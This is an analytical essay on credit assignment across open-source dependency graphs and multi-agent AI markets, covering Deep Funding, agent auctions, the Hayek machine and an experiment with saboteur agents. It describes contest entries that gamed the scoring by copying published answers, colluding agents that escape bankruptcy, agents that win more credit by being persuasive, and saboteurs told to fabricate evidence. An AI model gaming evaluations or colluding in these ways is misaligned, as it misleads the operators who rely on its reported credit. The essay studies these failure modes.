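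Numerai could learn more by replaying past rounds with the stakes that another rule would have produced. As with the wholesaler's contract, it could use the actual prices if its own trades were small. But the replay would use predictions designed for the old rule, so it couldn't show what participants would have built, or which of them would have left, under the new one. Even a simple before-and-after comparison of the November formula can't begin until about the end of January 2027, when the first round to use it resolves.

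## Passing credit back through a graph of software dependencies

Open-source software, the freely available code that other programmers build on, has no measure comparable to the fund returns that Numerai can check its models against. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs financial programs, relies on thousands of open-source projects, and nobody can rerun its history without one of them. Deep Funding is an experiment in dividing money among these projects and the projects they depend on. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) credits the idea to Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, who offered $250,000 for the first round, with $170,000 for projects and $80,000 for people who built AI models to divide the money.

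Deep Funding estimates how much of the credit for a project belongs to each project it directly depends on. Few people could say how much a cryptography library has contributed to Ethereum as a whole, but the programmers who use it may be able to say how much of the credit for their own program belongs to it. The first graph had about 40,000 links between projects, far too many for people to judge, so AI models propose a share for every link and human jurors check a random sample. In the original design, the shares for the whole graph came from the model whose proposals were closest to the jurors' judgments on the sample.

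### From the graph to a payment

The organisers first list the projects that Ethereum uses directly and give each a share of the total. Each project then gets an originality score, the fraction of its credit that it keeps for its own work. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, suggest that Solidity, a programming language with few dependencies, might score 0.8, while the Brave browser might score 0.2 because it is built on Chromium. The rest of the credit goes to the project's dependencies. A dependency d receives

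credit(d) = Σ W(p) × (1 − O(p)) × w(p, d)

where the sum covers every project p that uses d. W(p) is the project's share of the total, O(p) is its originality, and w(p, d) is d's share of the credit that p passes on.

*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, written by the operators of the 2026 round, gives an example. Suppose go-ethereum, a program for running the Ethereum network, receives 10% of a $350,000 pool, or $35,000. With an originality of 0.8, it keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to its dependencies. A library with a tenth of go-ethereum's dependency credit would get $700, plus whatever it earned from other projects.

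Jurors set these shares indirectly, by comparing two projects at a time and saying how many times more valuable one is than the other. Suppose they judge A four times as valuable as B, B four times as valuable as C, but A only twice as valuable as C. No set of shares fits all three answers. The closest fit on a logarithmic scale makes A twice as valuable as B and B twice as valuable as C, which misses each answer by a factor of two. The shares are then 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The organisers have also used a version of this calculation, called Huber loss, that limits the influence of extreme answers.

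### Errors that multiply

Suppose a project holds 30% of the total credit and passes 20% of that to a dependency, which passes 10% of what it receives to one of its own dependencies. The last project gets 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6% of the total. If each of the three shares is overstated by half, the last project gets 0.45 × 0.3 × 0.15, or about 2%, which is 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times its correct share.

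Independent errors do less damage because they partly cancel. If each share is equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or too low, the typical error after three steps is a factor of about 2. Errors also partly cancel when a library receives credit from many projects. A consistent bias doesn't cancel, and it would grow with each handover in a chain of agents. Over ten handovers, overstating each share by 10% would make the final credit 2.6 times too high.

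Payouts are especially sensitive to errors in originality scores. If a project's true score is 0.8 and jurors give it 0.9, the project gets an eighth too much, but each of its dependencies gets only half the money it should get from the project.

Multiplying local shares can misassign credit even when each share is correct. Suppose a program has two equally valuable functions, and a library does all the work for one of them. The library deserves half the credit for the program. But if Ethereum uses only that function, the library deserves all the credit the program earns from Ethereum, not the half that multiplication gives it.

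### How far jurors agree

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons. Exactly two jurors voted on each of 60 pairs of projects that Ethereum uses directly, and they chose the same project 63% of the time. Most of these projects are similar in importance. Further down the graph, where projects range from essential libraries to minor scripts, jurors agreed on 89% of the 28 pairs with exactly two votes.

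Two jurors choosing at random would agree half the time. If each pair has a right answer, all pairs are equally hard, and jurors make mistakes independently, then 63% agreement means that each juror is right about 75% of the time, and 89% agreement means about 94%. But jurors who share a prejudice would also agree, so the agreement rates are better evidence of consistency than of accuracy.

Jurors were less reliable about how much more valuable one project was than another. Allan Niemerg, who built a tool for collecting their judgements, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the median multiplier they gave was 5, while the shares that best fitted all their answers implied a median of 1.8. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing Ethereum programs. After the fitting, Solidity had about 25% of all the funding, an effect the juror had no way to see.

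David Gasquez, who won the 2025 model-building contest, writes in his notes on the experiment, *Deep Funding*, that the shares are inconsistent because there is so little data, and that erratic jurors affect them disproportionately.

More data would help, but it has been hard to get. The trial took about nine months to collect roughly 650 comparisons from 45 jurors. Niemerg's tool, Verdict, opened to the public in December 2025, and Buterin helped publicise it. Three months later, about 20 people had completed the process. Most of the data came from jurors the organisers had approached personally, and almost all the judgements about dependencies came from sessions in which Devansh Mehta, who leads the programme, met with a project's maintainers.

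Niemerg concludes that the main obstacle was motivation, since experts got nothing for their time. He proposes that a project should receive money only if someone associated with it completes the evaluation. That would bring in people who know the software well, but they would be judging how much of the money their own project should keep.

### When jurors see the AI's answer

Verdict also gives jurors AI-written summaries of the projects, which many jurors praised, and a recommended answer with a multiplier. Niemerg first had a language model imitate individual jurors, but it tended to choose the first project and to use round multipliers such as 5. He then based the recommendations on a set of shares Gasquez had produced, and told the model to disagree with those shares less than 10% of the time.

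Maintainers see a table of dependencies with the AI's shares of credit already filled in, and they correct the ones they disagree with. They typically changed four to seven in a list of about 70, which made the task manageable. In one session, a maintainer raised the share of a dependency that mattered to upcoming work the AI had no information about.

However, a spot check is most useful when the checker hasn't seen the answer. Maintainers who leave an AI's figure unchanged may agree with it or may just have no better figure in mind. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, contest entrant Anas used Verdict's pre-filled shares as the strongest guide to the jury's answers, reasoning that most jurors probably edit only a few. A model can therefore score well by predicting another model's suggestions. To measure the effect, the organisers could hide the suggestions from a random half of the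 jurors and compare the two groups.

### Models that copied the jury

Contest entrants earn prizes for matching the jury, and some focused on the scoring rather than the software. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* (2025), duemelin chose to trust only the competition's own data and "its explicit scoring formula". In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* (2026), Omniacs.DAO described an approach, suggested by ChatGPT and Grok, that used the public leaderboard as feedback for a search.

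The clearest case is an entry by Achankun in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. Entries are scored by the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the jury's, with lower scores being better. Achankun had reduced the score from 0.43 to 0.26 by the time the organisers released the jury's shares for 50 of the 98 projects on 3 June. Achankun then copied those shares, gave the other 48 projects almost nothing, and reached first place with a score of about 0.00000000005.

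That score shows only that the entry reproduced the published answers. Another entrant, Ash, estimated that 39 projects missing from the released comparisons together deserved 19 to 25% of the total. Ash had also tested a model by hiding each of the 50 published projects in turn, which gave an error of about 0.24. A model with that error would send about 12% of the money to different projects than the jury would. The organisers held back some jury data for the final ranking, which should penalise entries that only copied the public answers. Entrants were still waiting for that ranking after the contest closed on 19 June.

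One entry ranked projects with PageRank, which gives a high score to software that many other important projects depend on. Its correlation with the jury's ranking was −0.13, which is close to no relationship for so few projects. Jurors favoured specifications and the programs that run the network, which few other projects depend on, over widely used cryptography libraries. Those libraries can still earn money through the projects that use them, but the result shows that the structure of the graph can't replace the jury's judgement.

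### From a contest to a market

The contest had other weaknesses. A builder could submit several models and win a prize with whichever happened to fit, and every model had to assign a share to every project, including those its builder knew nothing about. Yeung and colleagues therefore proposed setting the shares with a prediction market, where they expect most traders to be AI models.

Each project has a token that eventually pays the share of a dollar that the jurors give the project, so a full set of tokens pays one dollar. Suppose go-ethereum's token costs 3 cents and a trader expects the jurors to give the project 5%. The trader makes 2 cents on each token bought at 3 cents if the forecast is right, and buying pushes the price up. Projects get money based on the final prices, and the jurors' answers determine which traders profit.

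Traders bet on a project's originality by buying "UP" or "DOWN" tokens. If a project buys its own UP tokens until the price implies 100% originality, and jurors then rate it at 80%, each UP token pays 80 cents and each DOWN token pays 20 cents. The project loses money on the tokens, and the traders who bet against it gain.

Jurors can't evaluate every project's originality or dependencies, so those tokens pay out only for the projects they do evaluate. If traders don't know which projects the jurors will choose, they have a reason to price all of them carefully. This argument assumes that the projects are chosen at random, but Yeung and colleagues also want jurors to examine projects whose prices are volatile or whose evaluation someone has paid for. If rivals mostly pay to challenge inflated scores, prices will reflect how jurors judge suspicious projects rather than typical ones.

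A trader also profits from predicting jurors' mistakes. Yeung and colleagues write the expected payout as w + b, where w is the project's true share and b is the jurors' average bias. They argue that keeping the jurors' identities secret would prevent traders from estimating b, so prices would approach w. Secrecy might hide one juror's peculiar tastes, but traders can still learn the jury's general preferences from earlier comparisons, as the contest entrants did without knowing who would vote next.

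In the 2025 trial, model builders bet more than $10,000 on their predictions for 45 projects. Of ten who received a trading subsidy, five made a profit and three had a small loss. The operators supplied about $44,000 so that traders could always buy and sell, and got back about $38,000. They regard the roughly $6,000 they lost as the cost of the information, assuming that trading brought the prices closer to the jurors' answers.

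### The 2026 round

The trial took its shares from the winning contest model rather than the market. Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding* uses those shares to split donations among the 45 projects. It lists donations of only 5 USDC (about $5) and 5 CRV, another crypto token.

The next round has $350,000 for 98 projects, and market prices are supposed to decide the split. According to Gitcoin's *About This Round*, an evaluator's judgement may override the price if the operators suspect manipulation or the price is very volatile. By the time of the operators' 2026 report, about 50 evaluators had supplied roughly 500 judgements, only 50 of them about originality. A committee of three, including Mehta, decides which judgements count. The operators added Deep Funding's own code to the list of eligible projects.

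Trades in the market came to only $1,500. A project that raised its price by one percentage point would gain $3,500 in funding, before passing on its dependencies' share. The project could lose money on the tokens it bought to raise the price, and whether the extra funding would justify that loss depends on how much money the operators have put into the market. If they put in too little, small trades move prices a lot, but if they put in too much, even well-informed traders can hardly move them.

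The operators planned to settle the market and fix the allocations only after GG25, Gitcoin's next funding round. Gitcoin's summary of the 2026 round reports payouts for several other funding methods, but for Deep Funding it gives only the size of the pool and the number of evaluations. It does not indicate that projects have received any of the $350,000.

### Opinions instead of effects

The best argument for Deep Funding is that it can give an answer where methods based on reruns can't. An AI agent reduced 13,099 possible links between the 98 projects and their dependencies to 5,314 relevant ones for about $10 to $15. A language model then made roughly five comparisons for each remaining dependency. Jurors typically took 1.3 minutes for a comparison of this kind, so these comparisons would have taken people almost 600 hours. The local questions also make the result easier to challenge,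 because a maintainer can dispute one share without having to value all of Ethereum.

But all this effort goes into predicting what jurors would say. Gitcoin's *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* describes a related experiment in which 11 models tried to predict how an earlier funding round would divide $1.5 million. The best had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing. That is good evidence that a model can anticipate a funding decision, but the error doesn't measure whether the decision was good.

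The judges that read records of agent runs had the same weakness, but researchers could compare their answers with real reruns. Nobody has a procedure for testing whether Deep Funding's final shares are right. Gasquez, whose model set the shares in the trial, makes this objection in the same notes, *Deep Funding*, and writes that "we need falsifiable hypotheses" to show that the method is better than others. He also points out that the choice of formula for combining jurors' answers has a very large effect, and that the formula used in the pilot gave 30% of the money to the repository of Ethereum's improvement proposals, which jurors thought unreasonable.

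Some small-scale tests are possible. For example, when a project replaces a dependency, its maintainers could record how much work the change took and what broke. If jurors gave that library a large share because it seemed hard to replace, but the maintainers replaced it in an afternoon, the share was probably too high.

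## Letting agents pay one another

Deep Funding relies on jurors and models to estimate how much each project owes to the projects it depends on. A chain of agents could assign this credit without outside judges if each agent had to buy the work it builds on. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Harvard and MIT in which language-model agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step, and the agent that takes the last step collects the reward, so each agent's credit is the money it makes.

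### Three payments and a reward

Suppose three agents act in turn, bidding 2, 5 and 8, and the finished task earns a reward of 10. The first agent has no predecessor, so it pays its 2 to the system, then receives 5 from the second agent, for a profit of 3. The second agent pays 5 and receives 8, and the third pays 8 and receives the reward.

Suppose the system also includes an agent that only rewords the record. Agents can bid only when awake, and a language model reads the record to decide whether to wake each one, so the record's wording can affect which agents bid. If the model wakes the third agent only after the second agent's results are reworded, the rewriter can win the auction with a bid of 6 while the third agent is still asleep.

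| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit | Receives with the rewriter | Profit with the rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Second | 5 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Rewriter | 6 | | | 8 | 2 |
| Third | 8 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The rewriter takes 2 of the second agent's 3 without adding anything to the answer. Leave-one-out would give the rewriter even more, crediting it with all 10, because without it the third agent would not wake and the team would earn nothing. The third agent has no reason to wake earlier, because it makes 2 either way. But a new version of the second agent could phrase its results so that they woke the third agent directly, and sell them for 8 again. Rival rewriters would also help. If one bid 7.9, the second agent's profit would recover to 2.9.

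An owner gains nothing by splitting one agent into two. If the second agent and the rewriter have the same owner, the payment between them cancels out, and together they make 3, the same as the second agent made alone. Under the Shapley value, by contrast, C's owner in the olive-oil team raised its share from 2/3 to 5/6 by splitting C's job.

However, the division depends entirely on the bids. With bids of 2, 3 and 4, the same work would earn the three agents 1, 1 and 6. Under the original bids, if the task fails, the first two agents still make 3 each while the third loses 8, even if the second agent made the mistake. The third agent breaks even when the team succeeds 80% of the time. If poor work by the second agent keeps the success rate below that, the third agent eventually runs out of money. The second agent loses income only later, when it can't find another buyer.

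### The bucket brigade and the Hayek machine

The payment rule comes from the bucket brigade, which the computer scientist John Holland described in 1985. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber explain how it worked in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. Holland's agents were simple rules that could post a message when the messages on a shared list matched their condition. Each rule had a strength, which served as its bank balance and determined its bid. The highest bidders posted their messages and paid the rules whose earlier messages had matched their conditions, so a rule that acted early could earn something from a later reward.

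Holland's system could create money out of nothing. It also let many rules act at once and usually split the reward among the rules active when it arrived, so a rule could profit by being active at the right moment even if it did harm. Chains of more than a few rules were rarely stable.

*Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) proposed a stricter market called the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. One agent at a time owns the whole problem, and only the owner can act on it, collect the reward and sell the problem to the next bidder. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) gives three principles behind this design: everything belongs to some agent, agents trade voluntarily, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. If agents also refuse to trade at a loss, a newcomer can make money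 only by increasing what the whole system earns from outside.

They tested it on a puzzle in which the agents had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks among three other stacks, and got a reward only at the end. The best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with stacks of 200 blocks, using hundreds of agents in sequence. The other learning methods they tried solved stacks of at most 8 blocks, even with the same built-in function for counting correctly placed blocks.

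Baum and Durdanovic then ran versions of the system that broke their rules. When agents could get money without solving puzzles, for example because newcomers brought it in from outside, they did that instead and stopped cooperating. When a tax drained money too quickly, the population collapsed into essentially random agents. The researchers also weakened property rights by letting lower bidders sometimes win, with a probability proportional to their bids. That version never solved a puzzle of more than six blocks.

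Even with the rules intact, Kwee and colleagues found the design hard to keep stable when they rebuilt a later version with a few changes of their own. Their rebuild stopped improving at stacks of five blocks.

### Rent, bankruptcy and newcomers

In Economy of Minds, all the agents in a population run on the same language model but have different prompts, bids and bank balances. An agent's prompt tells it when to wake and what to do. Every agent pays rent at regular intervals, and the system removes those that run out of money. It replaces them by copying the prompts of wealthy agents with small changes, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation, or by rewriting the prompts of failed agents to correct their mistakes, which they call exploration.

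A newcomer sets its bid slightly above the highest rival bid in the first auction it enters, and keeps that bid from then on. If the best rival bids 8, the newcomer might bid 8.1. It therefore wins its first auction and gets to act at least once, but it survives only if acting earns it more than 8.1 on average.

This rule can disrupt a team that already works well. Kwee and colleagues started their version of the Hayek machine with five agents that had evolved in Baum and Durdanovic's earlier version and could solve the block puzzle together. These agents reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 puzzles. Progress was much slower once agents could have children, probably because the children outbid the original five. Economy of Minds limits such damage by replaying the task whenever an agent goes bankrupt. Before the replay, it removes the bankrupt agent and restores the other agents' balances,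 so no agent keeps the profit from selling to a newcomer that failed immediately.

The system still breaks the old rule about conserving money. In the Hayek machine, a parent paid for its child's starting balance. In Qi and colleagues' algorithm, newcomers bring money that no other agent has paid, while rent and payments to the house take money out. An agent could survive for a while by selling to newcomers that overbid but have enough money to absorb the loss. Qi and colleagues report no collapse of the kind seen in the Hayek machine. When they raised the rent tenfold, mean accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell only from 43.9% to 41.8%. Conserving money may matter less here because each agent starts with a capable language model rather than random code.

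### Results

The MATH experiment started with a planner, an executor and a verifier based on Llama-3.1-8B, with each reply limited to between 64 and 256 tokens. This team solved 15.9% of the problems. After training on 100 other problems, it solved 57.0% in the best run.

| Test | Trained team, mean | Trained team, best | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
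| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 50.0% for a debating team |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% mean and 5.0% best for GEA |

The mean on MATH is 8 points below the score officially reported for the same model working alone. The market greatly improved a team of restricted agents, but it didn't reliably make that team better than one unrestricted agent.

In the financial test, each agent could use only one of four research tools. A single agent with all four scored 45.0%, as did the team before training. GEA, a method in which unrestricted agents improve by sharing experience, scored 50.0%. With only 20 test questions, the trained team's mean was half a question better than the debating team's score. The scientific test also had 20 questions, and its best score is the highest from several stages of training.

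The engineering results are stronger. In designing how a chip should run a neural network, the trained team reduced a combined measure of energy and delay to 39.3, compared with 43.1 for a single agent using the same model and 80.2 for a specialised search method. Most of the improvement over the specialised method therefore came from using a language model at all. In a task to cut the cost of sending data between cloud regions, the team's best program reduced the cost to 657. The cost was 930 with OpenEvolve, a single coding agent that improves its program by evolution, and 999 with a team that made repeated attempts without evolving. The paper gives 673 as the trained team's average in one place and as its best cost in another, but either way it is well below the other two results.

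The researchers also removed parts of the system and repeated the financial test.

| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No copying of wealthy agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No rewriting of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Auctions added 4.5 points to the mean, which is about one question. Copying and rewriting prompts mattered much more. But no version kept the copying while choosing the parents another way, such as at random or by a shared team reward, so the results don't show whether the payments identified the agents most worth copying.

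The researchers added an agent with access to all the tools to the financial team. It multiplied briefly, but its numbers then fell back to one, while two families of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each.

An agent can also lose its income without getting any worse. In the scientific test, one family of executors gradually learned to check its own equations and results. In a later task, the verifiers judged that they had nothing to add and stayed inactive, and the team got full marks in only three steps. Verifiers still pay rent while they are idle, even if they would be useful on the next task.

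### What the payments measure

Qi and colleagues connect the payments to two standard ideas about credit. The first is continuation value, the reward a team can expect from a given point onwards. If the next winner's payment equals the continuation value on average, then an agent's expected income is the immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leaves behind. Many reinforcement-learning methods judge an action by this sum. The result almost restates its assumption, since it only replaces the payment with the value the payment is assumed to equal.

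The second result covers tasks whose steps form a graph without loops. If the next winner's bid equals the value that the remaining steps can produce, a payment measures the agent's marginal contribution, apart from a baseline. In the example, if the situations the three agents bought were really worth 2, 5 and 8, their profits of 3, 3 and 2 would be the value each one added. The paper calls this credit "Shapley-like", but the credit is based only on the order in which the agents acted, not on an average over every order. Using only that order could leave both searchers in the olive-oil team with no credit.

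Both results need prices that vary with the quality of the work, but a fixed bid is the same for careful and careless work. Suppose the third agent succeeds 90% of the time after careful work by the second agent and 50% of the time after careless work. With a reward of 10, the careful work is worth 9 and the careless work 5. If the third agent receives both equally often, it can afford to bid up to 7. A bid of 7 underpays careful work by 2 and overpays careless work by 2. The prices could differ only if different agents bid for each kind, such as a specialist that recognised careful work and bid almost 9 for it.

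Baum and Durdanovic's agents calculated a new bid for each situation. In one puzzle they solved from the sliding-car game Rush Hour, the winning bids rose from 6.7 to 13.9 over five auctions, and the reward was 13. Bids stayed low in puzzles the agents failed to solve. Qi and colleagues tried several other rules, including bids chosen by the language model, and found that fixed bids worked best. They acknowledge that each fixed bid averages over all the situations in which the agent wins.

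They also prove that selection can bring fixed bids close to their average value. Agents that bid too much go bankrupt, and newcomers outbid those that bid too little. The proof assumes that situations recur, payoffs are stable and there is always a chance that a good newcomer will appear. But payoffs depend on the other agents, which keep changing, and training lasted only 30 to 100 tasks in four of the five domains.

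If the bids did converge, profits would no longer reflect each agent's contribution. A copy of the third agent could bid 9.9 instead of 8 and still make money. The second agent's work would then sell for 9.9, so a copy of the second agent could bid 9.8, and so on down the chain. Eventually almost the whole reward would go to the house. Kwee and colleagues saw bids converge in a small maze with a reward of 100. Every agent on the route ended up bidding 100 and receiving 100, so none made a profit, although each was needed to reach the goal. Their accumulated wealth still ranged from about 104 to 951, presumably because some had earned more before the bids converged.

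### When agents choose their own bids

An experimenter can set the bids of a private team, but agents with different owners would choose their own bids. In the first example, if the third agent had no rival, it could cut its bid from 8 to almost nothing and keep nearly the whole reward.

In a simulation in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020), agents had to move along a row of positions to a reward at the far end. When each winning bidder paid its own bid and no other agent had the same skill, the agents learned to bid close to zero, so hardly any money reached those that had made the early moves.

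The remedy starts with a second-price auction, in which the winner pays only the second-highest bid and so can't lower its price by bidding less. But if the previous agent still receives the highest bid, the system has to create the difference between the two bids. In the simulation, an agent that moved away from the goal learned to outbid the one that moved towards it. The version that worked best passed on exactly what the winner paid and had two copies of every agent, so that each had an equal rival.

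Chang and colleagues prove that with such copies, honest bidding is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own bid. Without the copies, agents can get stuck in a bad equilibrium. In their example, an agent that values a situation at 1 bids 100, while a more capable agent that values it at 2 bids 0. The less capable agent wins and pays nothing, and the better one would have to pay 100 to replace it.

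Copies that distort Shapley values can therefore make agents bid more honestly, but only if the copies compete. Two copies with the same owner could both bid low. Bankruptcy won't necessarily stop them, because payments within a group cancel out. Qi and colleagues point out that colluding agents can survive as long as the group as a whole doesn't lose money.

### From payments to reputation

Tomašev and colleagues want credit to pass through chains of agents in an economy with many owners. In their example, Agent1 answers a user's question with help from Agent2, which depends on Agent3, which depends on Agent4. The user sees only Agent1, but the others should also receive credit for the answer according to how useful each was. Over time, this credit becomes a reputation that lets the more useful agents charge more. The researchers expect agents to specialise because each would earn most from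 the work it does best.

The proposal doesn't specify how to measure what Agent3 contributed to Agent2's success. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Exchange*, treat this as a separate problem from choosing who does the work. On their proposed platform, groups of agents would bid for a user's task, and a calculation such as the Shapley value would divide the proceeds within the winning group. They argue that agents can produce more together than they could in total separately, and a group's bid doesn't show which members produced the extra value.

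A reputation based on payments would repeat the errors in those payments. With a fixed price of 7, careless agents would look as good as careful ones. Prices also tend to rise along a chain. In the first example, the last agent received 10 and the first received 5 because the last was closer to the reward, not because it worked better. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that more capable agents tend to negotiate better deals and that agents may exploit one another's weaknesses. A high income could therefore be a sign of good bargaining.

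The olive-oil wholesaler would also have a problem with timing. If the agents paid one another in March, C would have its money, and a better reputation, eight months before anyone knew whether the contract had made money. If the contract lost money, the last buyer would bear the loss. To base C's reputation on the outcome, the wholesaler would have to keep a record of the chain and wait until November.

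## Choosing which agents stay

If the wholesaler has to choose next year's agents before November, it will use whatever credit it has by then. A selection error changes which agents do the work in every later round, whereas a payment error affects one agent once. Selection can fail even with accurate credit, as when the wholesaler removed every agent with a credit of zero, or a developer picked two copies of the same training example. Inaccurate credit adds two more problems, bias and noise.

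### How bias compounds

In a simple model of selection, each agent gets work in proportion to its weight, and after every round the operator multiplies that weight by one plus the agent's credit. Suppose analyst X improves the outcome by 0.02 per round but writes so persuasively that a judge gives it a credit of 0.06. Analyst Y improves the outcome by 0.05, but its dry reports earn only 0.03. They start with equal weights. After 50 rounds, the ratio of X's weight to Y's is

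(1.06 / 1.03)^50 ≈ 4.2

so X does 81% of the work. With accurate credit, Y would have had 4.3 times X's weight.

Over the 50 rounds, the average true effect, weighted by each agent's share of the work, falls from 0.035 to 0.026, while the average credit rises from 0.045 to 0.054. The operator's figures therefore show steady progress while the pool gets worse. This happened at Numerai, where large stakers kept their influence while lowering the fund's returns.

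Bias does little damage if it is the same for everyone. If the judge overrated both analysts by 0.04, Y would still end up with 4.0 times X's weight. The biologist George Price published a general rule for such cases in 1970. In this model, it gives the change over one round as

change in average true effect = cov(credit, true effect) / (1 + average credit)

where cov is the covariance across the pool. In the first round, X's credit is 0.015 above average and its true effect 0.015 below, while Y's are the reverse. The covariance is −0.000225, and the average true effect falls by about 0.0002. Selection improves the pool only when agents with more credit also tend to have larger true effects.

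### Noise, delay and luck

If the judge is right on average, but each agent's credit varies randomly from round to round with a standard deviation of 0.1, then X, the worse analyst, has the larger weight about 25% of the time after 10 rounds and about 7% after 50. With the biased credits and the same noise, X has the larger weight about 75% of the time after 10 rounds and about 93% after 50. More rounds therefore help correct errors caused by noise, but they make a biased judge more likely to give X the larger weight.

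An operator may need many outcomes to tell which of two agents is better. Suppose one agent succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%. After n outcomes each, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is about √(0.5/n), so the 5-point gap equals two standard errors when n is 800. A team that made 50 purchasing decisions a month would need 16 months to make 800, and would then wait another eight months for the last outcome. Even then, the measured gap would be less than two standard errors about half the time.

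Few operators will wait for enough outcomes to compare every agent reliably, and the alternatives favour agents that get results quickly or get lucky. A cautious operator might give more work only to agents with a proven advantage. If an agent checks 100 invoices a day and its success rate is 5 percentage points higher than its rival's, eight days of results can prove the difference, while an agent that forecasts the price of oil may never have enough results to prove the same advantage. A less cautious operator might rank agents by success rate, however few outcomes each has. If 100 agents each have a 50% chance of success, about three of them will have a perfect record after five outcomes and will rank above an agent that has succeeded in 70% of 800 attempts.

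Weights that grow with each result also favour agents whose results come early. Suppose a fast agent earns 0.02 in credit every month. A slow agent deserves 0.05 a month, but its results take eight months to arrive. By then the fast agent's weight has grown by 17% and the slow agent's hasn't changed. An operator who drops the agent with the lowest weight at that point loses the better one. In a market that charges rent, the slow agent might already be bankrupt.

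The usual remedy is exploration, or giving some work to agents with poor or short records. Without it, an agent with an undeservedly bad record gets no work and can't correct the error, whereas one with an undeservedly good record gets more work, and the new results soon correct it. Exploration corrects errors from noise and delay but not bias, because the same judge would overrate X's new reports too.

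*Organon* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent improves programs by choosing earlier versions to modify. On one programming problem, the selection rule put about 90% of its weight on the best version, although several versions had already been tried three or more times without improvement. Later, six of eight attempts went to a group of eight nearly identical versions, while an attempt outside that group produced the largest gain of the run. The agent then rewrote the rule to reserve some attempts for branches with untried ideas.

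### A pool with six saboteurs

*Credit Where Credit Is Due* (Tritthart and Zehle, 2026) tested how well a shared team reward works for selecting agents when the pool includes saboteurs. Ten agents, all running Google's small open model Gemma 4 12B, answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from different documents. Of the four honest agents, two could read documents and two could submit answers. The other six had harmful instructions, such as to invent evidence, cite false sources or overwrite the answer at the last moment. The selection methods had no information about which agents were harmful.

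The researchers' own method is called CATS, short for Contrastive Attribution Topology Search. It starts with a graph of permitted links between agents, each with a 15% chance of appearing in a team. In each of four steps, CATS draws four teams at random and gives all of them the same 100 questions. A larger model acts as the judge. It compares the four teams' attempts at each question and gives every participating agent a credit between −1, for harmful, and 1, for helpful. An agent's advantage is its average credit after subtracting the mean credit for each question. For a link that leads to agent v, CATS then calculates

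new log-odds = old log-odds + 6 × advantage of v

An advantage of +0.2 raises the link's probability from 15% to 37%, and one of −0.2 lowers it to 5%. CATS permanently deletes links that fall below about 13%, along with any agent that the remaining links no longer reach. After the fourth step, it keeps the best-scoring of the last four teams.

Tritthart and Zehle compared this with two searches that also tried 16 teams. Score-only search follows the same steps but gives every member of a team the same advantage, which is the team's score minus the average score of the other three teams. Random search leaves all the probabilities at 15% and keeps the best-scoring of the 16 teams. The researchers ran each method three times with different random seeds and tested the chosen teams on 100 new questions.

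| Method | Saboteurs and score, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average saboteurs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATS | 0 of 3 agents, 58% | 0 of 2, 64% | 0 of 3, 57% | 0 | 59.7% |
| Random search | 2 of 5, 60% | 3 of 6, 54% | 1 of 3, 59% | 2.0 | 57.7% |
| Score-only search | 0 of 2, 27% | 4 of 5, 22% | 0 of 1, 24% | 1.3 | 24.3% |

Random search was almost as accurate as CATS, and the 2-point difference could easily be chance. But all of random search's teams contained saboteurs. They evidently did too little damage on these questions to show up in the score, though they might do more harm on another task.

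Score-only search seems to have done badly mainly because it removed useful agents as well as saboteurs. Two of its three teams had no saboteurs and still scored only 27% and 24%. None of the honest agents could both read documents and submit an answer, so the team with only one member must have answered without reading anything. The update rule makes such losses likely. If a team scores 10 points below the others, the probability of each of its links falls from 15% to 9%, barring other updates, and the search deletes them all. A good reader can therefore be lost after one step if its first team includes a saboteur. Shared team rewards commonly cause such errors, and the search used too few teams for them to cancel.

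However, Tritthart and Zehle didn't tune the score-only search separately. Smaller updates or a more lenient deletion rule might have made it much better, so the result is evidence against this particular search rather than against team scores in general. The gap was much smaller on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, where CATS scored 48.0% and score-only search scored 42.7%. CATS was ahead in all three runs, and its teams used 54% fewer tokens.

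Three runs are enough to show that CATS didn't avoid the saboteurs by luck, because randomly chosen teams of three, two and three agents would all be honest only about once in 6,750 tries. But three runs are too few to show how often CATS would fail. If it let in a saboteur half the time, it would still have a one in eight chance of completing three runs without one.

The judge can compare several real attempts at the same question, which is easier than imagining a team without one of its members, as other judges had to. Zehle (2026) introduced this kind of comparison in *CANTANTE* to improve agents' prompts, arguing that it is hard to judge an agent's work in absolute terms without knowing what good work on that task looks like. Tritthart and Zehle still don't treat the credits as measurements of cause and effect. The credits had a correlation of 0.86 with success, but this doesn't validate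 the credits because the judge could see the scores.

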